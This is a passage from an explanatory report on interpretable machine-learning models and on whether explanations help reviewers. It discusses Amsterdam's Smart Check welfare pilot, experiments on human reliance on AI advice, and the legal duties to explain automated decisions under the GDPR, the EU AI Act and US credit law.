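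The insurer can't rely on a published ranking to choose a readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBM was among the best at predicting quantities, but for sorting cases into two classes, such as fraud and no fraud, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next. The insurer would have to try several methods on its own claims. It may also help to train a black box first. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), sets of 5 to 30 rules taken from a large tree model were more accurate than small tree-based models built directly from the data.

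All these results concern tables, where each column already means something. A single dot in a scanned timesheet has no meaning, so a scorecard that gave it points would explain nothing and would probably predict badly. With images and free text, a neural network usually has to find the meaningful features first. Much of the work on concept models therefore began with pictures, for example by measuring how much "feathers" and "beak" matter to the classification "bird". An insurer could train a network to detect whether two signatures match and enter the answer in a scorecard. The examiner could then check the scorecard's addition, but would have to look at the signatures to check the network's answer.

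### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes how the city tried a readable model on welfare applications. Amsterdam had earlier used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Everyone could have understood how it calculated scores, but it was still a bad way to choose whom to investigate. In 2019, officials began to design a replacement called Smart Check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more applications with errors.

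The city chose an EBM with 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the labels in this data were open to subjective interpretation. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

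Caseworkers were to receive a label, "worth investigating" or "not worth investigating", and an explanation of which data had led to it. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to keep staff from trusting the label too much.

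Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on about 11 months of earlier applications and had investigators re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
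| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the second measure, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but by the third, flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

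To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that had merited investigation and more to those that had not, and they did the opposite for Western applicants. In tests, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

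In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since over half the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. That would explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias, though chance may have contributed to the reversal because there were so few applications.

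Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project's manager had wanted another year to refine the algorithm. The city had spent an estimated 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros on a consulting firm. It went back to using caseworkers, who were still biased.

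The model's readable form helped the city and the journalists examine what it computed for an applicant. Reading the model could not show how often it was wrong about women or Dutch nationals, because that depends on what investigators find. Some critics would have objected even to an accurate model. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had called for an end to the experiment, arguing that checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

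### Who supplies the reason?

Suppose Smart Check's curve for the number of addresses rose steeply after the third. A caseworker could tell an applicant exactly how much her five addresses had added to her score. But, as with a SHAP share, the figure would not show whether having many addresses is a good reason to investigate someone. People may have many addresses because they are hiding a partner's income or because they can't find a flat they can afford.

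The older rule-list method that Mainali and colleagues compared with ExMo gave one woman without diabetes a probability of 0.6, partly because "serum_insulin (0.0) is below 16.0". In this dataset, an insulin level of zero means that nobody recorded a measurement. The explanation describes the rule correctly and looks like a medical reason, but it is based on a missing value.

A learned rule or curve shows which conditions went with the outcome in past data. Like MYCIN's rules, it doesn't include the reason those conditions should count. A person still has to supply that reason, which is manageable when the model is readable. SHAP produces a new list for every claim, but an EBM with 15 inputs and five pairs has only 20 parts, so the insurer's experts could write a rationale for each part and review it whenever the developers retrain the model. If the experts can't find a good reason for "19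 hours and a new provider together: +1.5", the developers can remove that table and measure how many frauds the model then misses.

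## Do explanations help reviewers to judge better?

An insurer could write a good explanation for every rule and every part of its model and still not know whether the explanations help its examiners decide better. Studies of explanations measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether reviewers accept the system's advice more often, whether they get better at accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and whether their final decisions become more accurate.

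Suppose a system advises examiners whether to pay or refuse each of 100 claims, and its advice is right for 80 of them. The table compares the examiners' decisions without an explanation to their decisions with two invented kinds of explanation, one that persuades them and one that helps them check the advice.

| Explanation | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | All advice accepted | Correct decisions |
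|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Persuasive | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |
| Helps to check | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

With the persuasive explanation, examiners accept the recommendation on 12 more claims, but six of those recommendations are right and six are wrong, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. A vendor who measured only acceptance would still choose this explanation. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

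In this example there are only two options, so an examiner who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. With more options, a person can correctly reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people who sort pictures into 1,000 categories with a system that is right 10 percent of the time. Both always recognize when it is right and accept its answer, and otherwise they work alone. If one is 80 percent accurate alone and the other 50 percent, they reach 82 and 55 percent accuracy with the system.

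Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by results. Suppose a loan officer follows the same advice on two identical applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. If we judge by results, the officer relied on the system appropriately only once. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer had good reason to expect the system to do better than the officer would alone.

### Auditors and expert systems

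The early experiments with auditors mostly measured acceptance. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that performed audit tasks. The system offered a trace, a strategy explanation or what the researchers called a justification, which corresponds to the rationale for a rule. The justification changed the auditors' attitudes most.

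This is evidence that people want reasons as well as a record of steps. It doesn't show that the auditors judged better, because the experiment measured their beliefs about the system's conclusions. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive explanation of a wrong conclusion could also do the most harm in those fields.

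*The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (Arnold, Clark and colleagues, 2006) reports how 146 insolvency professionals, 64 partners or managers and 82 more junior staff, used explanations from a working system. The system offered some explanations while people entered the facts of a case and others after it gave its recommendation. The junior staff made more use of the early explanations and of definitions, while the senior staff preferred explanations of the recommendation and of procedure.

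Both groups were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. Experts who used more of the explanations that came after the recommendation followed it more closely. The explanations may have persuaded them, but the experts chose which ones to open, so those already inclined to agree may have read more.

More agreement can be an improvement if auditors start out too sceptical. In *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) cite an experiment where auditors discounted the same contradictory evidence more heavily when they believed it came from an AI system than from a human specialist. They predict that vague explanations make this worse, because auditors then think less about the evidence and rely more on who supplied it. An explanation that overcame this prejudice would raise both acceptance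 and accuracy, but showing this requires a study that records whether the advice was right.

### Fraud analysts and feature attributions

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations of a trained model on three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed 1,300 payments to an online retailer, all cases where the retailer's model was uncertain. For the first 200, they saw only the transaction data. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the last 900, they also saw the six inputs that contributed most to the score, as calculated by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution method.

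The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. With it, they were right 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, since half the payments were fraudulent. Explanations improved their accuracy somewhat, but the gain could have been due to chance, and they never became as accurate as they had been with the data alone.

The mix of cases may have caused some of this. Only about 15 percent of the payments these analysts normally review are fraudulent, and someone used to that rate will approve too many in a sample where half are. In every stage, the analysts caught at most about a third of the frauds.

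Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the usual 15 percent. The analysts reviewed 500 payments with each of seven versions of the screen and could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two versions showed placebo explanations, one listing inputs picked at random and the other listing irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

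The researchers also measured mistakes in money. They calculated

lost revenue = (0.8 × value of honest payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds let through) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

In this formula, a legitimate 100-dollar order is worth 400 dollars to the retailer, 100 now and 300 in future business. Blocking it costs an average of 80 dollars, because the retailer has a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing the future business. Letting through a fraudulent order of the same size costs 300 dollars in lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

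| Shown to the analysts | Jesus and colleagues: accuracy | Seconds per case | Amarasinghe and colleagues: accuracy | Seconds per case | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
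| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The later averages include a ten-minute penalty for each case sent to a senior colleague, and the analysts sent only 2.2 percent of cases instead of 5.9, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Lost revenue hardly changed, because the analysts blocked fewer honest payments but caught no more frauds, and missed frauds cost the retailer much more.

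The explanations added no significant benefit to the score. The analysts took about 15 seconds longer per case with SHAP and TreeInterpreter. They did about as well with the placebos as with the real explanations, so the content of the real ones seems to have made little difference to their decisions.

The explanations made the analysts more confident. They were completely sure of their decision in 24 percent of cases with the score alone and in 36 percent with LIME. Yet lost revenue was highest with LIME, though this difference may be due to chance. The analysts rated the placebos as poor information but made decisions of similar quality with them. Their own opinions on whether LIME helped would therefore have been misleading.

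The study had only three analysts, all at one retailer. They saw the versions in a fixed order, so they may have learned to ignore the explanations by the time the placebos appeared. In interviews, they said the explanations had pointed them to parts of the data, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted facts related to their organisation's past decisions.

### Following the system when it is wrong

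Larger experiments can show separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had credited explanations with raising accuracy in settings where the system was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one of these studies, people detecting fake reviews scored 51 percent alone and 75 percent with help, but the system alone scored 87 percent, so they would have improved more by always agreeing with it.

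Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

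On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the system 84 percent. When people saw the system's answer and its confidence, they reached 89 percent, better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. When they also saw the words behind the answer highlighted, they reached 88 percent. Explanations chosen or written by a person instead of a program also brought no significant improvement.

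The average combines two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented "persuasive" case. But for the book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5 percent when the system was wrong. Most people could recognize the system's mistakes about books without help, and the researchers suggest that participants became more careful after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

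*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

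The results depended heavily on whether people or the system were better at the task. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people recognized birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the system 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the same kind of system 73 percent, and the two together only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the system. If so, an examiner's knowledge of home care may matter more than what the software displays beside the score.

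### What trials since 2025 add

Most of these experiments tested highlighted words or lists of inputs, whereas current systems can write out their reasons in full. The 2025 study *AI Knows Best?* gives some evidence about written reasons. Its participants made decisions about tutoring with help from a system that was right 80 percent of the time. Explanations helped most when they combined written reasoning with highlighting, but the improvement was modest. In most versions of the experiment, people with the system's help were still less accurate than the system alone.

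Novices followed the system more often than experts did. This made them more accurate overall, but they also accepted more of its mistakes, while the experts rejected too much good advice. Arnold's senior insolvency professionals were open to persuasion by the explanations they read, so experience doesn't seem to have the same effect everywhere. An insurer would have to find out whether its own examiners tend to accept bad advice or reject good advice.

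In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) ran a much larger analysis. They had AI agents find and code 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which yielded 1,955 results. As before, people with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

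By contrast, systems that gave explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is the broadest evidence so far in favor of explanations, but it may not mean that people judged the advice better. The gain would also be larger if explanations merely persuaded people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. No similar link was reported for the stricter comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

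The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. They tested each feature of the experiments separately, so the experiments with explanations may have differed in some other way that mattered. They also did not correct for the number of tests. The analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it provides little evidence about a fraud score with SHAP values.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study design in which participants see the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision, so that researchers can separate the persuasive effect of the advice from the effect of its explanation. It concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, and that studies should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

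Most participants in this research are still not professional reviewers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns that studies of lay people and online workers can show only how people in general decide with AI. These participants may also put in little effort. The experiments with three fraud analysts therefore remain useful despite the small sample.

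### Is it cheaper to check the answer than to redo the work?

Fok and Weld propose an explanation for these mixed results, which is that explanations improve a decision to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Their example is a system that is asked whether a maze has a way through. If the system only answers "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether the path crosses a wall.

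Highlighting part of a text helps a reader check some answers more than others. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that one line. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the critic may have hated the film.

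Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. It did in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three showed complementary performance, and in those three people did just as well with only the system's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves after the outcomes were known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction tested in advance.

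Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea directly. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of being right, and accept the advice unchecked if checking isn't worth it. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI.

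In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, the explanation reduced over-reliance. Making the explanation easier to follow reduced it further. The experiment varied the effort deliberately, so it provides stronger evidence than a comparison of different studies.

Suppose a full review of a home-care claim takes 40 minutes. An examiner with forty claims can fully review 12 of them in an eight-hour day and has to guess at the rest. If the system's explanation for each claim can be checked in five minutes, for example that the rota has one carer at two addresses at 2 p.m., the examiner can check all forty explanations in 200 minutes and still have time for seven full reviews where a check raises doubts. An explanation like "New provider: +0.27" would save almost no time, because confirming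 that the provider is new doesn't help the examiner determine whether the carer did the work.

The account fits the fraud analysts' results well. The analysts couldn't tell from the six inputs that mattered most to the score whether the cardholder had made the purchase, so they had to read the transaction data anyway and spent extra time on the explanation. The account also fits the beer reviews, where the highlighted words couldn't replace reading the review.

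This account explains less well why explanations helped people catch mistakes about books, or why written reasoning brought a small gain in the tutoring experiment. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by exposing a fault. If a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung, a doctor can disregard the diagnosis. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be rare, since a system can be wrong for a plausible reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then the doctor still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

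Some decisions depend on outcomes that reviewers can't check at the time. A loan officer can confirm an applicant's income but not whether the applicant will repay, and a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. A claims examiner, however, has to determine whether a visit took place, and someone may have a record of it. The account therefore predicts that explanations can help claims examiners more than loan officers, provided the explanations name evidence that the examiner can check. Neither experiment with the fraud analysts tested such explanations.

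Even when a reviewer can check an explanation, finding it wrong may not show that the conclusion is wrong. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no other way through. Similarly, if the rota is wrong about the two addresses, the claim may still be false for another reason. Fok and Weld add that someone choosing the shortest of three routes needs to see more than one of them. An examiner deciding between fraud, pooled billing and a typing error likewise needs to know what evidence would support each. The text on the 16-hour rule begins to provide this by naming two innocent causes.

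Fok and Weld consider it more important that people can verify an explanation of a single decision than that the explanation is faithful to the system's computation. They cite studies in which people decided no better with a model they could read than with post-hoc explanations of a black box. Rudin's case for interpretable models also rests on the need to find faults in the model itself, so these studies don't refute it. But an insurer shouldn't expect its examiners to make better decisions just because it switches to a readable model.

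Organisations can also try to make reviewers think harder, as Amsterdam planned to do with training and written instructions for Smart Check's caseworkers. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment that forced people to engage with the task, for example by making them wait before they saw the explanation. The participants rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice, so they did no better overall than people who had no AI. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

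Rewarding accuracy had a clearer effect. When Vasconcelos and colleagues paid more for correct answers in the maze task, over-reliance fell. An insurer that pays its examiners per claim closed creates the opposite incentive, because examiners earn less when they spend time checking explanations.

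## What must the affected person be told?

An examiner who refuses the home-care claim must still write to the provider. What the letter must contain depends on the country, whether the provider is a person or a company, and how much of the decision the examiner left to the software. Most of the leading cases come from credit, welfare and employment, and few concern insurance claims.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

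The most important European case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria, whom the court calls CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. It did so after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this. The company had already sent CK a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court instead of complying, arguing that trade secrecy protected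 everything else.

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from what Dun & Bradstreet had told her how it had arrived at her score. She could tell from the equal weighting how much each item could count, but not whether her age or address had helped or harmed her. The decision became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it thought the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the decision.

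CK sued again. The Administrative Court of Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose, and the expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value, for example an age band.

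The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the information.

The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information that CK received, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the phone operator had received an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. The explanation was vague, and it also seemed to describe a different result from the one that led to her being denied the contract.

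### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful". In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. The Court of Justice reasoned that the purpose of the right to an explanation is to help people contest certain automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for those decisions.

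A company can't meet this standard merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had obtained the result that led to the refusal, including why this differed from the result it had sent CK. A reason code that names the wrong factor should also fail this requirement. But CK noticed the problem only because the two results contradicted each other, and someone who receives a plausible but unfaithful list of factors has no such contradiction to alert them.

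The judgment doesn't give CK a general right to inspect other people's scores, and a company can still keep its formula from the public. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law rules out such a blanket exception.

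The Court of Justice also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it is probably the easiest way for the owner of a black-box model to comply. If Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that she would have passed with an address in another district, she would have learned that her address mattered and could have objected to its use. But she still would not have known what other data counted or how the model combined them, so a single counterfactual seems to explain little of the "procedure and principles". The Court left the national court to decide whether it is enough.

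The judgment also does not clearly entitle CK to hear why an address should count as evidence about credit. The court relied on guidelines in which Europe's data protection authorities ask companies to find simple ways to convey the rationale behind a decision or the criteria they used. Because of the "or", a company may be able to comply by naming its criteria without justifying them.

### When the duty applies

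The duty is tied to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can also demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

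In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had supplied information about a woman to a lender, which then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. The court rejected the argument that the word "solely" excludes credit agencies because they only supply scores and lenders make the decisions. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the decision, and it would lack the information the agency holds.

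The decision on the home-care claim is solely automated if the insurer's software refuses every claim that scores above 0.80, but not if an examiner opens the timesheets, hears from the provider and often pays such claims. The decision is harder to classify if the examiner has the power to overrule the score but almost never does. The data protection authorities' guidelines do not count a token check as human involvement, and they require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A record of how often examiners overruled the score would give the insurer some evidence of whether their review was more than a token check.

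The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a self-employed carer could demand an explanation but a home-care company could not, even if the same model refused both claims. The company would have to rely on its contract with the insurer or on other law.

The duty to explain can apply to the 16-hour rule as well as the model. Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, so an insurer that used the rule to refuse claims without a human check would have to explain the rule to a self-employed carer whose claim was refused.

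### Did Article 86 of the AI Act move?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that applies even if a human made the final decision. Under Article 86, a person can ask for one if an organisation based a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That organisation, not the company that built the system, must then clearly explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

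The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or help public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The credit entry excludes fraud detection, and the insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing, not claims. Article 86 therefore seems not to cover the home-care insurer's fraud model, though it would probably cover a similar model that a welfare office used to reclaim a carer's benefits.

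Many handwritten rules also fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, so a bare 16-hour threshold is probably not an "AI system", and Robodebt's averaging probably wasn't either. The boundary is less clear for larger rule-based programs. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the Act, adds a list of system types with a code for "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems", so a program like MYCIN could count as AI.

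The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed many of the Act's duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers hurried it through so that the new deadlines would take effect before the original date of 2 August 2026. For Annex III systems, it postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95, and the revised timetable does not mention Article 86.

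The new law therefore left the start date of Article 86 itself unchanged. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, as have the other provisions that were not already in force and that the new law did not postpone. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms this reading in general terms.

However, Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. It covers "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that until then no system on the list legally counts as high-risk. A refused applicant could reply that Annex III already exists and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. The bank's argument seems stronger, because Article 6 also determines which systems on the list are exempt because they pose no significant risk.

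The Parliament and Council's revised Article 111 exempts from the Act any high-risk system already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced a credit model in 2025 and does not significantly change its design might never have to explain a decision under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

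Two other duties are also postponed until December 2027. Developers will have to give the organisations that use high-risk systems instructions for interpreting the output, and those organisations will have to tell people that such a system is involved in decisions about them. Until then, a caseworker may lack the information to explain a score, and the applicant may not know that there was one.

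### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR in the same package as its amendments to the AI Act. Lawmakers then split off the AI Act amendments and passed them first. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that under the proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, because it appeared to keep the article's structure.

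A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), still describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but it would make the contract exception easier to use. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, though it would have to choose the least intrusive of any equally effective automated methods. A phone operator could then automate its credit checks with less legal risk, but it would still have to explain the results under Article 15.

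The same draft would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the company showed that the person was abusing the right of access, for instance by offering to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. People like CK rely on this right to obtain an explanation. CK's requests would not have counted as abusive, but a company reluctant to explain its scores might claim that such requests were.

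None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still applies as it did in CK's case. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this is due in February 2027.

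### Refused credit in the United States

American law gives no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but since the 1970s the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing an application, whether a loan officer or a computer makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender must either state the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant of the right to request them.

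Under Regulation B, a lender's reasons must be specific and must be the principal reasons for its decision. The regulation expressly rules out just referring to internal standards or just telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. For example, "Your score was 0.87 and our limit is 0.80" would not be adequate.

The official commentary on Regulation B adds detail that reads as if its drafters had reason codes in mind:

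- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- No fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The last point separates this duty from a duty to justify. In the commentary's example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan. Applicants therefore have a right to be told the kind of reason that Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive, but not why it makes sense.

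The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark or with all applicants, or use another method that gives similar results. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicant shows that the choice of comparison can change which reason comes first. Two lenders with the same model could therefore send the same person different reasons, and both might comply.

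In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lending, published a circular on complex algorithms. The agency warned that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if they can't see how their model works. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the circular along with dozens of other guidance documents.

The withdrawal removed the agency's plainest statement on black-box models and suggested that the agency would be less eager to enforce the duty. It did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary, and none of these makes an exception for complicated models. A lender that can't identify the principal reasons for a refusal still can't lawfully issue the notice, and applicants can still sue for damages. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a consumer's credit score to disclose the score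 and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects businesses, though larger ones may have to ask for the reasons. If a bank refused the home-care company a loan, the Act would entitle the company to reasons, but the GDPR would not. The Act doesn't apply to an insurer's refusal of a claim.

### When the state decides

People can switch lenders, at least in theory, but not tax offices. Courts have therefore tested public bodies' algorithms against constitutional and human rights as well as data protection law.

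In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It upheld the law because of its safeguards. The authority must disclose in the decision that it used an algorithm, and explain the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. If the person appeals within the administration, officials may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The law also kept sensitive data, such as health data, out of such decisions.

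The Constitutional Council then required the authority to understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it was applied to their case. The authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

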